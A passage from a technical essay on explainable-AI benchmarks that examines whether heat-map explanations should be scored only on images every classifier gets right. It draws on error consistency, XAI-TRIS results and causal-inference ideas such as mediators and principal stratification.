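Leaving out wrong predictions also settles which class to explain. When a classifier calls a slice with irregular lesions "regular", an explainer can show the evidence for the class it chose or for the class it should have chosen, and the two heat maps may differ a lot. When the prediction is right, these are the same class. (A wrong prediction needn't produce a bad heat map, though. A classifier may look at exactly the right lesion and misjudge its outline.)

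The example assumes the tie at 0.70. If B used fewer of the lesions than A, a perfect explainer would have a lower top-n precision on B even when scored only on the samples every model gets right.

### How the set shrinks

Every model added to the comparison can only remove images. If model $i$ has accuracy $a_i$ and there are $N$ test images, then

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-a_i)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{|J|}{N} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

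The upper limit applies when the mistakes overlap as much as possible, so that the least accurate model's mistakes include everyone else's. The lower limit applies when no two models fail on the same image, or when the mistakes together cover the whole test set. If the models fail independently, the expected share is the product of their accuracies. For models that are all 95% accurate, this gives:

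| Number of models | Smallest possible share | If errors are independent | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The share of images that ten accurate models all classify correctly may therefore be anywhere from half to nearly all. Adding an eleventh model with 60% accuracy caps this share at 60% and could reduce it to 10%.

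Adding a weak model also changes the scores of all the others, because they are then averaged over fewer and probably easier images. Suppose model C joins A and B and gets 480 of their 780 shared images right. On those 480 images A averages 0.72 and B 0.76, while on the other 300 A averages 0.668 and B 0.604. Both average 0.70 over the 780. With C included, only the 480 count, so B leads by 0.04 even though A, B and the explainer are unchanged.

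A score on a jointly correct set is therefore meaningful only for a particular pool of models, and a benchmark can't add a new model to an old table without recalculating every row. The minimum accuracy in the first step limits how much the set can shrink. With a floor of 80%, any two models are both right on at least 60% of the images, and any three are all right on at least 40%.

Comparing the models two at a time, on the images both get right, would keep C's errors from affecting which images are used to compare A and B. However, each pair would then be compared on different images, so the results might not form a ranking. For example, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

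### Measuring the overlap in mistakes

The size of the set depends on how often the models fail on the same images. The simplest measure is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, but accurate models often agree by chance. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent models with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of images, so this share mostly reflects their accuracies.

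Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency, which corrects for this. Let $c_{obs}$ be the observed agreement, and let $c_{exp}$ be the agreement expected from independent models with accuracies $a$ and $b$:

$$c_{exp} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, here measures how closely two models agree in which images they get right and wrong. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different ones.

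Models A and B agree on 780 + 30 = 810 of the 1,000 images, so $c_{obs} = 0.81$. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77 of them. Error consistency is then (0.81 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or about 0.17.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the jointly correct set for two models:

$$\frac{|J|}{N} = ab + \frac{\kappa\,(1-c_{exp})}{2}$$

For A and B, the first term is 0.76, the share expected from independent errors, and the second adds 0.02. Two models with 95% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.7 would both be right on 93.6% of the images, compared with 90.25% if their errors were independent. For three or more models, the pairwise values don't determine how many images every model gets right.

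Error consistency is only partly disentangled from accuracy, though Geirhos and colleagues presented it as disentangled. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, stress that a difference in accuracy between two models limits the values their error consistency can take. Even if A were right on every image that B gets right, their error consistency would be only 0.35. If only one model is perfect, the value is 0, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. For equally accurate models, a value of 0.7 is what one would get if the second model copied 70% of its outcomes from the first and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

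The estimates are also noisy, so Klein and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the images and recomputing the value. They found that many published differences in error consistency between vision models are not statistically significant. For A and B, the 95% interval on 1,000 images would be roughly 0.11 to 0.24. It is that wide mainly because the value depends heavily on the 30 images that both get wrong.

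### How much real networks overlap

In practice, the overlap can be very large. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of one image network on ImageNet, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size or the random starting weights. The variants averaged 69% accuracy, and their error consistency with the original network was about 0.7 whichever of these had changed.

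All 13 networks in the comparison correctly classified 48.2% of the 50,000 validation images, or 24,100 images. If their errors had been independent, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8%, or some 400 images. Every network misclassified another 14.3%, and at least one network, but not all, classified the remaining 37.5% correctly.

The pattern persisted in a second pool of 11 very different networks, including a highly compressed one, a vision transformer and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. In this pool, 46.0% of the images were easy under a slightly looser definition that allows one network to fail. Meding and colleagues also found high error consistency on CIFAR-100, a smaller photo collection, and on a synthetic dataset they generated, so planted data may behave similarly.

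This helps sample size, because the jointly correct set needn't shrink to almost nothing as the pool of models grows. But it also means that the set consists largely of images that nearly any network would get right. People can recognise such images. When Meding and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of images, one easy and one impossible for the networks, the volunteers picked the easy one 81% of the time.

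Meding and colleagues then removed the images that were easy or impossible for the whole pool of networks. Error consistency on the remaining images fell sharply, in many cases nearly to zero. They conclude that the easy and impossible images had hidden real differences between the networks. They say the fall is not a trivial result of the removal, because two networks could still agree on the remaining images.

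They are right that nothing forces the value to zero, but some fall is unavoidable. Every pair of networks agrees on an image that all of them get right or all get wrong, and removing agreements from a pair that sometimes disagrees always lowers $\kappa$.

The jointly correct set leaves out exactly the images on which networks differ most in their answers. If the networks also differ most in their decision features on those images, restricting an explanation benchmark to the jointly correct set will make their explanations look more alike than they are over the whole test set. Meding and colleagues did not compare heat maps, so their experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

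High error consistency also does not mean that two networks use the same features. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. For example, two classifiers can fail on the same blurry slices and still rely on different lesions in the clear ones.

### The protocol in XAI-TRIS

XAI-TRIS combined the restriction with a minimum accuracy of 80%. Clark and colleagues compared three architectures: a linear classifier, a four-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network. For each task and background, they tried 20 values of $\alpha$, the weight that sets how clearly the shapes stand out, and looked for one at which average accuracy over ten trained models reached 80%. They used the linear classifier only for the linear task because it can't do better than chance on the others.

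They then computed heat maps for the test images that every suitable classifier got right. Each test set had 2,000 images, and the models' average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

| Task | Classifier | White noise | Smooth noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 89.7 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| | Fully connected | 87.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| | Convolutional | 90.1 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
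| Multiplied shape and background | Fully connected | 85.8 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 98.5 | 91.3 |
| Moved and rotated shapes | Fully connected | 88.9 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | Fully connected | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Every model passed the accuracy floor, but large gaps in accuracy remained. With moved and rotated shapes on white noise, the fully connected network reached 88.9% and the convolutional network 100%. The restriction makes the models equally accurate on the scored images, but their overall accuracy still differs.

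In that task, for one network of each kind, the images both networks get right are the same as those the fully connected network gets right, about 1,780. Compared with scoring each network on all the images it gets right, the restriction changes nothing for the weaker, fully connected network and removes about 220 images from the stronger network's average.

Clark and colleagues trained each architecture five times, so the set of samples every model gets right also depends on whether repeated trainings count as separate models. Five fully connected networks averaging 88.9% accuracy could all be correct on anywhere from 44.5% to 88.9% of the images, and on about 56% if their errors were independent. A benchmark restricted to this set should therefore report its size and which trained models define it.

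Architectures still differed under this restriction. Explanations for the convolutional network scored best in the task with moved and rotated shapes, while those for the fully connected network did relatively better in the XOR task and the task that multiplies shape and background. In the linear task, the architectures mostly had similar scores. Clark and colleagues found that the architectures' heat maps differed both in which mask pixels they highlighted and in which background pixels they wrongly highlighted.

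The XOR task is the most informative here because both networks were right on at least 99.9% of the images. Wrong predictions and unequal samples can therefore have had almost no effect on the explanation scores, with or without the restriction. Any difference between the scores must come from what the networks do when they are right, or from how the explainers handle the two architectures. Higher accuracy also doesn't reliably bring a higher explanation score, even on shared images. In the multiplied task, the convolutional network was 14 percentage points more accurate on white noise, but the fully connected network tended to have better explanations across the task overall.

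To reach the accuracy floor with moved and rotated shapes on white noise, Clark and colleagues had to set $\alpha$ to 0.575, compared with 0.03 in the linear task. This made the shapes so conspicuous that they advise taking the results "with a pinch of salt". They suggest fixing $\alpha$ for all tasks as an alternative, which would make the tasks easier to compare but leave some classifiers below the floor.

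The MRI study by Oliveira and colleagues applied the same kind of restriction and was left with 2,371 slices.

### Comparing explanations directly when both models are right

The jointly correct set can also help when there is no mask. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, compared heat maps from different models with each other. They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five models, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the heat map from the model that had not trained on it with those from the four that had. The distance $\delta$ between two heat maps was 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their importance scores, so it was small when both models ranked the pixels in nearly the same order.

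They sorted these distances by whether the predictions were right. $S^{=}$ contains the pairs in which both models are right, and $S^{\neq}$ contains the pairs in which exactly one is right. They ignored pairs in which both are wrong. In the example with A and B, 780 images would go into $S^{=}$, 190 into $S^{\neq}$, and 30 would drop out.

Their first measure, mean generalizability or MeGe, uses only the both-right pairs:

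$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } \delta \text{ over } S^{=}}$$

It equals 1 when the heat maps agree perfectly. The second, relative consistency or ReCo, measures how well a single cut-off $\gamma$ on the distance separates the two groups:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\big[\,P(S^{=} \mid \delta \le \gamma) + P(S^{\neq} \mid \delta > \gamma)\,\big] - 1$$

If 90% of the distances up to the cut-off come from pairs where both models are right, and 70% of those above it come from pairs where one model is wrong, the value is 0.6. The idea is that two models that give contradictory answers should not have the same explanation.

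The two measures detect different failures. An edge detector doesn't use the model, so it would produce identical heat maps for all five models and a perfect MeGe. ReCo would reveal the problem, because the distances would be zero in both groups. Fel and colleagues noticed a milder version of this problem in explainers that multiply the importance scores by the pixel values. The image is the same for both models, so multiplying by it makes the heat maps more alike.

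To check the measures, Fel and colleagues damaged the models, either by adding noise to the weights of 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers or by training on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. An explainer can describe a bad model as faithfully as a good one, and a standard fidelity measure, which tests whether altering the highlighted pixels changes the output, stayed almost the same on ImageNet.

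MeGe fell even though it counts only images that both models get right, so the growing number of wrong predictions can't have lowered it directly. The heat maps for correct predictions must have become less alike. Restricting the test to correct predictions therefore doesn't remove the influence of a model's quality on its explanations, at least when the test measures stability. The experiment doesn't show how a score that compares heat maps with a mask would have changed.

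In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Fel and colleagues compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. Accuracy was comparable, at 78% plus or minus 4 points. Relative consistency was not:

| Explainer | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
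| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The size of the difference depends on the explainer, and for Grad-CAM++ its direction does too. MeGe also rose for every explainer except Grad-CAM++.

Fel and colleagues interpret the higher values as better explanations. This is reasonable if the five models use the same features whenever they classify a sample correctly, which is plausible for models of one architecture trained on mostly the same data, but much less so for models that differ in architecture or pre-training. If one classifier relies on the left lesion and another on the right lesion, their heat maps will be far apart and MeGe will be low, even if both maps are perfectly faithful.

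### What recent benchmarks do

Several recent evaluations keep only correct predictions but choose them separately for each model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested 15 explainers on two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For each classifier, they selected images it had classified correctly: 1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 pet photographs and 1,020 flower images. The two classifiers' sets differ, since 1,477 of the convolutional network's pet photographs had a usable mask, compared with 1,475 of the transformer's.

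This suits their purpose of comparing explainers. For a given classifier, all explainers are tested on the same images and predictions, so neither wrong predictions nor unequal samples can favour one of them. Kavak and Wachinger also take the same number of images from each class. A jointly correct set is not balanced by default, and a class that one model often misclassifies may almost disappear from it. Drawing the same number of images per class from the jointly correct set would fix this, if enough images remain.

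In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) likewise choose five correctly classified images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, separately for each model. One of their scores is insertion, which reveals an image region by region in order of importance and averages the model's output along the way. Their explainer gets 0.74 on CLIP and 0.61 on LanguageBind, another large model. These scores come from different images, as in the second row of the example with A and B, and also reflect how confident each model is in its predictions, so the gap doesn't show that CLIP is easier to explain.

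Chen, Liang and colleagues also evaluate misclassified images, as a separate task with its own score. On the model ImageBind, they compared 1,000 correctly classified images with 1,000 misclassified ones and counted the steps at which revealing another region lowered the model's response by more than 0.5. These drops were more frequent for the misclassified images, so averaging both kinds together would mix two different behaviours in proportions set by the model's accuracy. This is a good reason to score them separately.

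The joint restriction is not standard even for the datasets it was introduced on. Gjølbye and colleagues reused the XAI-TRIS and MRI data, raised the accuracy floor to 90%, and produced a heat map for every test image. Up to a tenth of their heat maps may therefore explain wrong predictions. This matters little when they rank explainers on one network, since every explainer is applied to the same wrong predictions, but it would matter if someone used their scores to compare the fully connected network with the convolutional one.

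Kelly and colleagues used both kinds of set, own-correct images for the size of the pixel sets and jointly correct ones for their location.

Published averages over the images each model gets right can't be converted into averages over the images every model gets right. Means of 0.673 and 0.696 could reflect a tie on the shared images, as in the example, or a clear lead for either model. Calculating the shared averages requires records of whether each model classified each image correctly and how its explanation scored. If a benchmark releases these records, others can find the shared images for any pool of models, including models released after the benchmark.

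## Whether accuracy is a confounder or part of the effect

How a benchmark's designers should handle accuracy depends on what they want to claim. If two explainers run on the same classifier, accuracy can't explain why one scores higher. If a single explainer scores well, that may be partly due to the classifier. If one way of training classifiers leads to better scores than another, it may do so partly by raising accuracy, and a comparison that removes differences in accuracy would then remove some of the benefit.

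### "This explainer is better than that one"

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from cause to effect. For an explanation benchmark, the basic diagram is

$$\text{explainer} \rightarrow \text{heat map} \leftarrow \text{classifier} \rightarrow \text{accuracy}, \qquad \text{heat map} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

No arrow leads from the explainer to accuracy, so the argument is short:

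1. Both explainers run on the same classifier and the same images.
2. Running an explainer doesn't change the classifier's predictions.
3. Accuracy is therefore the same for both explainers, and something that doesn't vary can't cause a difference in score.

Oliveira and colleagues found that explainers applied to the same network got very different scores. This comparison needed no correction for accuracy.

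But the ranking may not carry over to another classifier. Suppose one explainer is perfectly faithful, and another marks all the lesions plus a little background whatever the classifier does, for a top-n precision of 0.9. The faithful explainer scores 1.0 and wins on a classifier that uses all four lesions, but scores about 0.25 and loses on one that uses a single lesion. The MRI study shows some sign of this, since pre-training on ImageNet hurt Deconvolution more than most other explainers. Oliveira and colleagues tested only one architecture, VGG-16, so it is hard to say how much rankings change in general.

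### "This explainer works well"

The diagram is the same, but now there is no second explainer to compare, and the heat map still has two causes. Getting from a high score to a faithful explainer takes two premises:

1. The heat map agrees with the mask.
2. The mask agrees with the classifier's decision features.

The score measures only the first, so classifier quality is a rival cause of the score.

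*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) measures how strongly a model's accuracy can affect the quality of its explanations. The study trained many models of widely varying test accuracy on each dataset and compared their explanations with the true relationship between features and outcome. For SHAP, an explainer that uses Shapley values, agreement with the direction of the true effects rose by an average of 0.104 for every 0.05 increase in accuracy. The data and the explainer stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the models.

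*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that testing explainers only on very accurate models is enough. It examined networks that classify sets of items, and took the attention weight a network gives each item as the explanation. Across repeated training runs of the same network from different random starts, accuracy and explanation quality were only mildly correlated. Even among the most accurate networks, some had good explanations and others had poor ones.

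The two findings are compatible. Accuracy probably predicts explanation quality well across models that range from bad to good, and much less well among models that are all good.

### "This training method gives better explanations"

In the hospital example, severity of illness was a confounder because it affected both which hospital patients went to and whether they died. Accuracy can't play that part when researchers train their own classifiers:

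1. The researchers choose the training method before any classifier exists.
2. Accuracy comes after training, so it can't have influenced the choice.
3. The training method affects accuracy.
4. Whatever makes a classifier more accurate, such as using more of the lesions, may also bring its heat maps closer to the mask.
5. Accuracy may therefore lie on a route from training to the score.

A variable on such a route is a mediator:

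$$\text{training} \rightarrow \text{accuracy} \rightarrow \text{score}, \qquad \text{training} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

Oliveira and colleagues call accuracy a "potential confound", but for a claim about pre-training, "mediator" is the more exact word. They even describe the route, since they expect a more accurate model to focus better on the relevant features. (Real confounders are possible when researchers compare models that other people trained. A laboratory with more data may both prefer a certain training method and get better explanations because of the data.)

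The total effect of training is the whole difference it makes to the score, by every route. The direct effect is the part that doesn't pass through the mediator. In a simple linear model, let $T$ be 1 for a new training method and 0 for the old one, let $A$ be accuracy in percentage points, and let $E$ be the explanation score:

$$A = a_0 + aT, \qquad E = e_0 + bA + cT$$

The total effect is $c + ab$, and the direct effect is $c$. Suppose the new method raises accuracy by 10 points, each point adds 0.01 to the score, and the method lowers the score by 0.04 in other ways. The total effect is then +0.06 and the direct effect is −0.04. A researcher who compares only equally accurate classifiers will correctly report the direct effect, which is that the new method makes explanations worse. But a hospital deciding whether to switch needs the total effect, because it would also get the gain in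 accuracy and so end up with better explanations.

Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, give a medical example with simulated data. More education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but with smoking held fixed, the apparent increase was 13 points. Education reduces smoking, and smoking raises the risk, so holding smoking fixed removes a route by which education protects. Smit and colleagues show that holding a mediator such as smoking fixed makes an effect look smaller only if the mediated route works in the same direction as the others, although epidemiologists often assume that it always does so.

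Accuracy is also an imperfect mediator, because the explainer never sees it. The decision features shape the heat map, and they also determine how many images the classifier gets right:

$$\text{training} \rightarrow \text{decision features} \rightarrow \text{heat map} \rightarrow \text{score}, \qquad \text{decision features} \rightarrow \text{accuracy}$$

Smit and colleagues explain that holding a consequence of a mediator fixed also holds the mediator partly fixed. Accuracy is a consequence of decision features, so comparing equally accurate classifiers removes an unknown share of the effect that runs through those features. The remaining effect is neither the total effect nor a purely direct one.

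### An attempt to separate the routes

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, tried to separate the direct and indirect effects of training settings on heat maps. They used 30,000 small image networks with the same architecture but randomly chosen settings, such as the optimiser and the type of initialisation. In their diagram, the settings influence the heat map both directly and through the network's prediction for the image, so the mediator is a single prediction rather than overall accuracy.

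They first measured how much the settings changed the heat maps in total. Then they shuffled the predictions, recomputed the heat maps, and measured again. Shuffling breaks the link between settings and prediction, so the remaining influence is roughly the direct part. For comparison, they used an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction, so all of the settings' influence on it passes through the prediction. Real explainers fell further short of this ideal in the more accurate networks. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction.

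Karimi and colleagues consider this undesirable, but a faithful explainer should produce some of it when networks reach the same prediction from different features.

To find the effect of an optimiser, they could compare it with others that give similarly accurate networks, or with others across networks of every accuracy. They point out that these comparisons answer different questions, and that in the second, accuracy changes along with the optimiser. They compared within accuracy bands, which makes sense for studying how explainers behave but would not show a practitioner which optimiser to choose.

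### Conditioning on something the treatment has changed

Holding a variable fixed, or conditioning on it, can also create a difference where there is none. Researchers condition on a variable when they adjust for it statistically, match cases on it, or drop cases because of it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against conditioning on anything the treatment may have changed.

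Their example is a school that randomly assigns students to a civics course to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. The researchers then compare only students who had the same level of political interest after the course. Suppose a third of the students have high interest whether or not they take the course, a third become interested only if they take it, and a third never do. These groups have turnouts of 80%, 50% and 20%, respectively, and the course has no effect on turnout.

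| Interest after the course | Turnout with the course | Turnout without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 80% |
| Low | 20% | 35% |
| All students | 50% | 50% |

The course seems to lower turnout by 15 points at both levels of interest because the persuadable students lower the high-interest group's average when they take the course and raise the low-interest group's average when they don't. Random assignment made the students who took the course similar to those who didn't, but conditioning on interest undoes this. Montgomery and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be any size and in either direction. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals conditioned on a variable that the treatment could affect.

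Scoring each classifier only on the images it gets right repeats the mistake with images, as in the example where this reversed the order of models A and B. Comparing only equally accurate classifiers can repeat it with training runs. Suppose pre-trained classifiers reach between 90% and 96% accuracy, and classifiers without pre-training reach between 84% and 91%. Matching them at 90% to 91% selects the worst pre-trained runs and the best runs without pre-training. If whatever lowered accuracy in the worst runs also made their heat maps worse, pre-training will look worse than it is.

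### Patients who die before the outcome is measured

Restricting the test to the jointly correct set also conditions on which images a classifier gets right, and training has changed that. The easiest way to see whether this is the same mistake is to compare it with a problem in medical trials. Some patients die before the researchers can measure the outcome, and a treatment may affect who dies. Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification for such cases in 2002.

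Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates it with a drug whose purpose is to improve quality of life two years later. The numbers are invented and deliberately extreme:

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Live | Live | 900 | 700 |
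| 40% | Live | Die | 600 | – |
| 20% | Die | Live | – | 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die | – | – |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. Only the always-survivors, the patients who would live under either treatment, have a quality of life under both, and the drug improves theirs by 200.

Comparing the survivors in each arm of the trial gives a different answer. A third of the survivors on the drug are always-survivors, and the rest are frail patients whom the drug saved, so the group's average quality of life is 700. The survivors without the drug average 750. The drug appears to reduce quality of life by 50, because the two groups contain different kinds of people.

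Rubin groups patients by the pair of outcomes they would have with and without the drug. The treatment a patient receives can't change this pair, so comparing patients within a group is fair. But each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, stress that researchers can't identify the always-survivors without strong assumptions. In Rubin's example, the trial data alone would be consistent with any effect between −200 and +200. A measurement taken before treatment can narrow this range if it predicts which group a patient belongs to.

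### Images in place of patients

The two problems match closely:

| Medical trial | Explanation benchmark |
|---|---|
| Patient | Test image |
| Drug or no drug | Model A or model B |
| Survival | Correct classification |
| Quality of life | Explanation score |
| Comparing the survivors in each arm | Comparing own-correct sets |
| Always-survivors | Jointly correct set |

A benchmark can run every image through both models, whereas nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. Researchers therefore see both outcomes for each image and don't have to infer which images belong to the always-correct group. Rubin writes that if researchers knew each patient's group, they could simply compare treatments within it. Restricting the test to the jointly correct set makes that comparison. The general warning about conditioning doesn't apply here because both models face the same images.

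For an image in the jointly correct set, replacing model A with model B never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a change in correctness can't explain a difference between the models on that image. But the models can still differ in overall accuracy and decision features, so the comparison doesn't measure a direct effect with accuracy held fixed. Oliveira and colleagues therefore followed their restricted analysis with a second one that used models of similar accuracy.

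A second difference is that a benchmark's designers choose to leave out misclassified images, whose heat maps can still be scored. Researchers in the medical trial have to leave out patients who died, because those patients have no quality of life to measure.

### A known group, but an easy one

The result holds only for images easy enough for every model in the pool to classify correctly. In Rubin's example, the always-survivors are 20% of the patients, and their gain of 200 doesn't measure the drug's effect on the 40% whom it keeps alive. Likewise, two training methods might give equally good explanations on easy slices and very different ones on slices with faint lesions.

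*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises two objections to effects of this kind in medicine. The group of people they apply to is unknown, and if that group is small or doesn't exist, it is unclear how the effects help with decisions. In a benchmark the group is known, so only the objection about size remains. If only 5% of the test images are classified correctly by all ten models, even a fair comparison on those images is of little help to someone choosing between the models.

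Membership in the always-correct group also depends on chance, because the group is defined by particular trained models, while a claim about a training method concerns all the models it might produce. Suppose one method gets a certain image right in 90% of training runs and another in 60%, independently. Both will be right in 54% of pairs of runs, but with five runs of each method, the chance that all ten are right is about 5%. An image that both methods get right 99% of the time would still have about a 90% chance of being included. Training more models makes the comparison of methods more reliable, but requiring every run to be right leaves an easier set of images. Comparing the runs in pairs and averaging the results avoids some of this loss, though each pair then has its own set of images.

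Finally, we can't conclude anything about explanations of errors from samples every model gets right. Users may need these explanations most, because debugging a classifier often starts with a wrong prediction. The evidence for this is indirect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explainer LIME, tested whether explanations help people choose between two text classifiers. One classifier was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on a new dataset (57.3% versus 69.0%). People who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that did better on the new data, even though the other had higher test accuracy.

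Explanations were therefore useful where accuracy was misleading. But the worse classifier was right on most of the original test data, so many of the explanations people saw may have been for correct predictions. A benchmark limited to correct predictions can still test whether an explanation exposes a bad reason behind a right answer, but not whether it would help someone find out why a classifier was wrong.

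### A narrow comparison or a broad one

Economists have had a similar argument about studies that reliably measure an effect, but only for part of the population. Angus Deaton compared this to letting the light fall where it may and then declaring that whatever it illuminates is what we were looking for. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replied that a credible estimate for a subgroup is better than an estimate for everyone that has little credibility.

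The same reply can be used to defend testing only on images that both models classify correctly. If the question is how explanations compare in those cases, a fair comparison on 60% of the images is better than a misleading one on all of them.

This defence is weaker when the question is which training method gives better explanations overall. Economists often have to settle for a subgroup because they can't observe everyone under both conditions, but benchmark designers can score every test image under both training methods. If they train enough models with each method, the difference in average scores is a fair estimate of the method's total effect on the score. This estimate includes the effect of accuracy, which is part of the benefit for someone choosing a training method. It is confounded only if someone reads it as an effect separate from accuracy.

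Imbens also doesn't recommend relying on one narrow estimate. He imagines California deciding whether to reduce class sizes, with studies available from Tennessee, Connecticut and Israel. None of these studies measures the effect in California, but together they are informative. The MRI benchmark could produce a similar range of evidence, because a single parameter sets how bright the lesions are. Repeating the restricted comparison with progressively fainter lesions would show whether the same training method still scores best as the images get harder.

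## What can still differ when both models are right

Two classifiers that both label an image correctly may still use different features and have different confidence. How much their features can differ depends on how much of the mask a classifier must use to label the image correctly.

In the XOR task, one shape alone does not predict the label, so a classifier that is right on nearly all images must use both. Either corner is enough in the linear task, and one lesion is enough in the MRI task of Oliveira and colleagues. Two classifiers could be right on every MRI slice without sharing a decision feature. The weak classifier that uses one lesion out of four can be right on a slice, but a perfect explainer of it will have a top-n precision of only 0.25. So when the evidence is redundant, joint correctness does not constrain which features the classifiers use.

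Even the XOR task leaves some redundancy within each shape. Clark and colleagues raise or lower all 256 pixels under a shape together, so every one of them gives a hint of the shape's sign. Suppose the shift is $d$ times the standard deviation of the noise, and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. A classifier that averages $k$ pixels of a shape then reads its sign correctly with probability

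$$p = \Phi(d\sqrt{k})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gets the label right if it reads both signs correctly or both incorrectly, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Pixels used per shape | Accuracy with faint shapes ($d = 0.2$) | Accuracy with clear shapes ($d = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 66.6% | 100% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 100% |
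| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

The clearer the planted features are, the less we can infer from a correct answer about which of them a classifier used. A classifier needs about 166 of the 256 pixels in each shape to reach 99% accuracy when the shapes are faint, but four are more than enough when they are clear. A perfect explainer of a classifier that used only those four would have a top-n precision of about 0.14, hardly better than random importance scores.

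### Lucky answers

High accuracy over many images limits which features a model can be relying on, but a model may get any single image right by luck. The four-pixel classifier is right on 55% of the images with faint shapes, and any image it gets right can end up in the set that every model classifies correctly.

Suppose a task has two equally common classes. A classifier knows the answer on a share $k$ of the images, where it is always right, and tosses a fair coin on the rest. Its accuracy is

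$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

Half of the coin tosses come out wrong and half come out right, so there are as many lucky answers as errors. Both make up $1-a$ of all images, and the lucky share of the correct answers is

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The share of correct answers that could be due to luck is 5% for a classifier with 95% accuracy, 11% at 90% and 25% at 80%. The last figure applies to a classifier that barely passes the accuracy floor in XAI-TRIS.

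Suppose a perfect explainer scores 0.80 when the classifier identifies the class from the input and 0.10 when it picks a class at random. Averaged over correct predictions, the explainer scores 0.763 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.625 for one with 80%. The score is lower for the less accurate classifier even though the explanations of its non-random predictions are just as good.

The calculation assumes that every error is a wrong guess between two equally likely classes. If the classifier makes some errors with high confidence instead, no lucky correct answers match those errors, and the lucky share of correct answers is smaller. The share can be larger if the classifier sometimes relies on an accidental background cue. If that cue gives the right answer 80% of the time, it produces four right answers for the wrong reason for every error. With $c$ equally common classes and guesses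 spread evenly over them, the share falls to $(1-a)/((c-1)a)$, which is negligible for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. But when a classifier has ruled out all but two dog breeds and guesses between them, it still has a one in two chance of being right by luck.

Requiring several models to be right may or may not filter out the luck. Take models with 80% accuracy, each of which guesses on 40% of the images:

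| How the models guess | Lucky share of a model's answers in the jointly correct set, two models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| On unrelated images | 25% | 25% |
| On the same images, with separate coin tosses | 14% | 2% |
| On the same images, all with the same default answer | 25% | 25% |

The middle row is the favourable case, because five classifiers guessing independently are seldom all right. The last row is also plausible, since classifiers can learn a default class, as the graph network did with "cycle". If all five predict "regular" whenever they detect no clearly irregular lesion, they will all be right on the same half of the slices they can't read.

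### The same answer with different confidence

A correct answer given with low confidence isn't necessarily a guess, because some classifiers are less confident in general. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) found large differences in confidence on images that both of the compared networks classified correctly.

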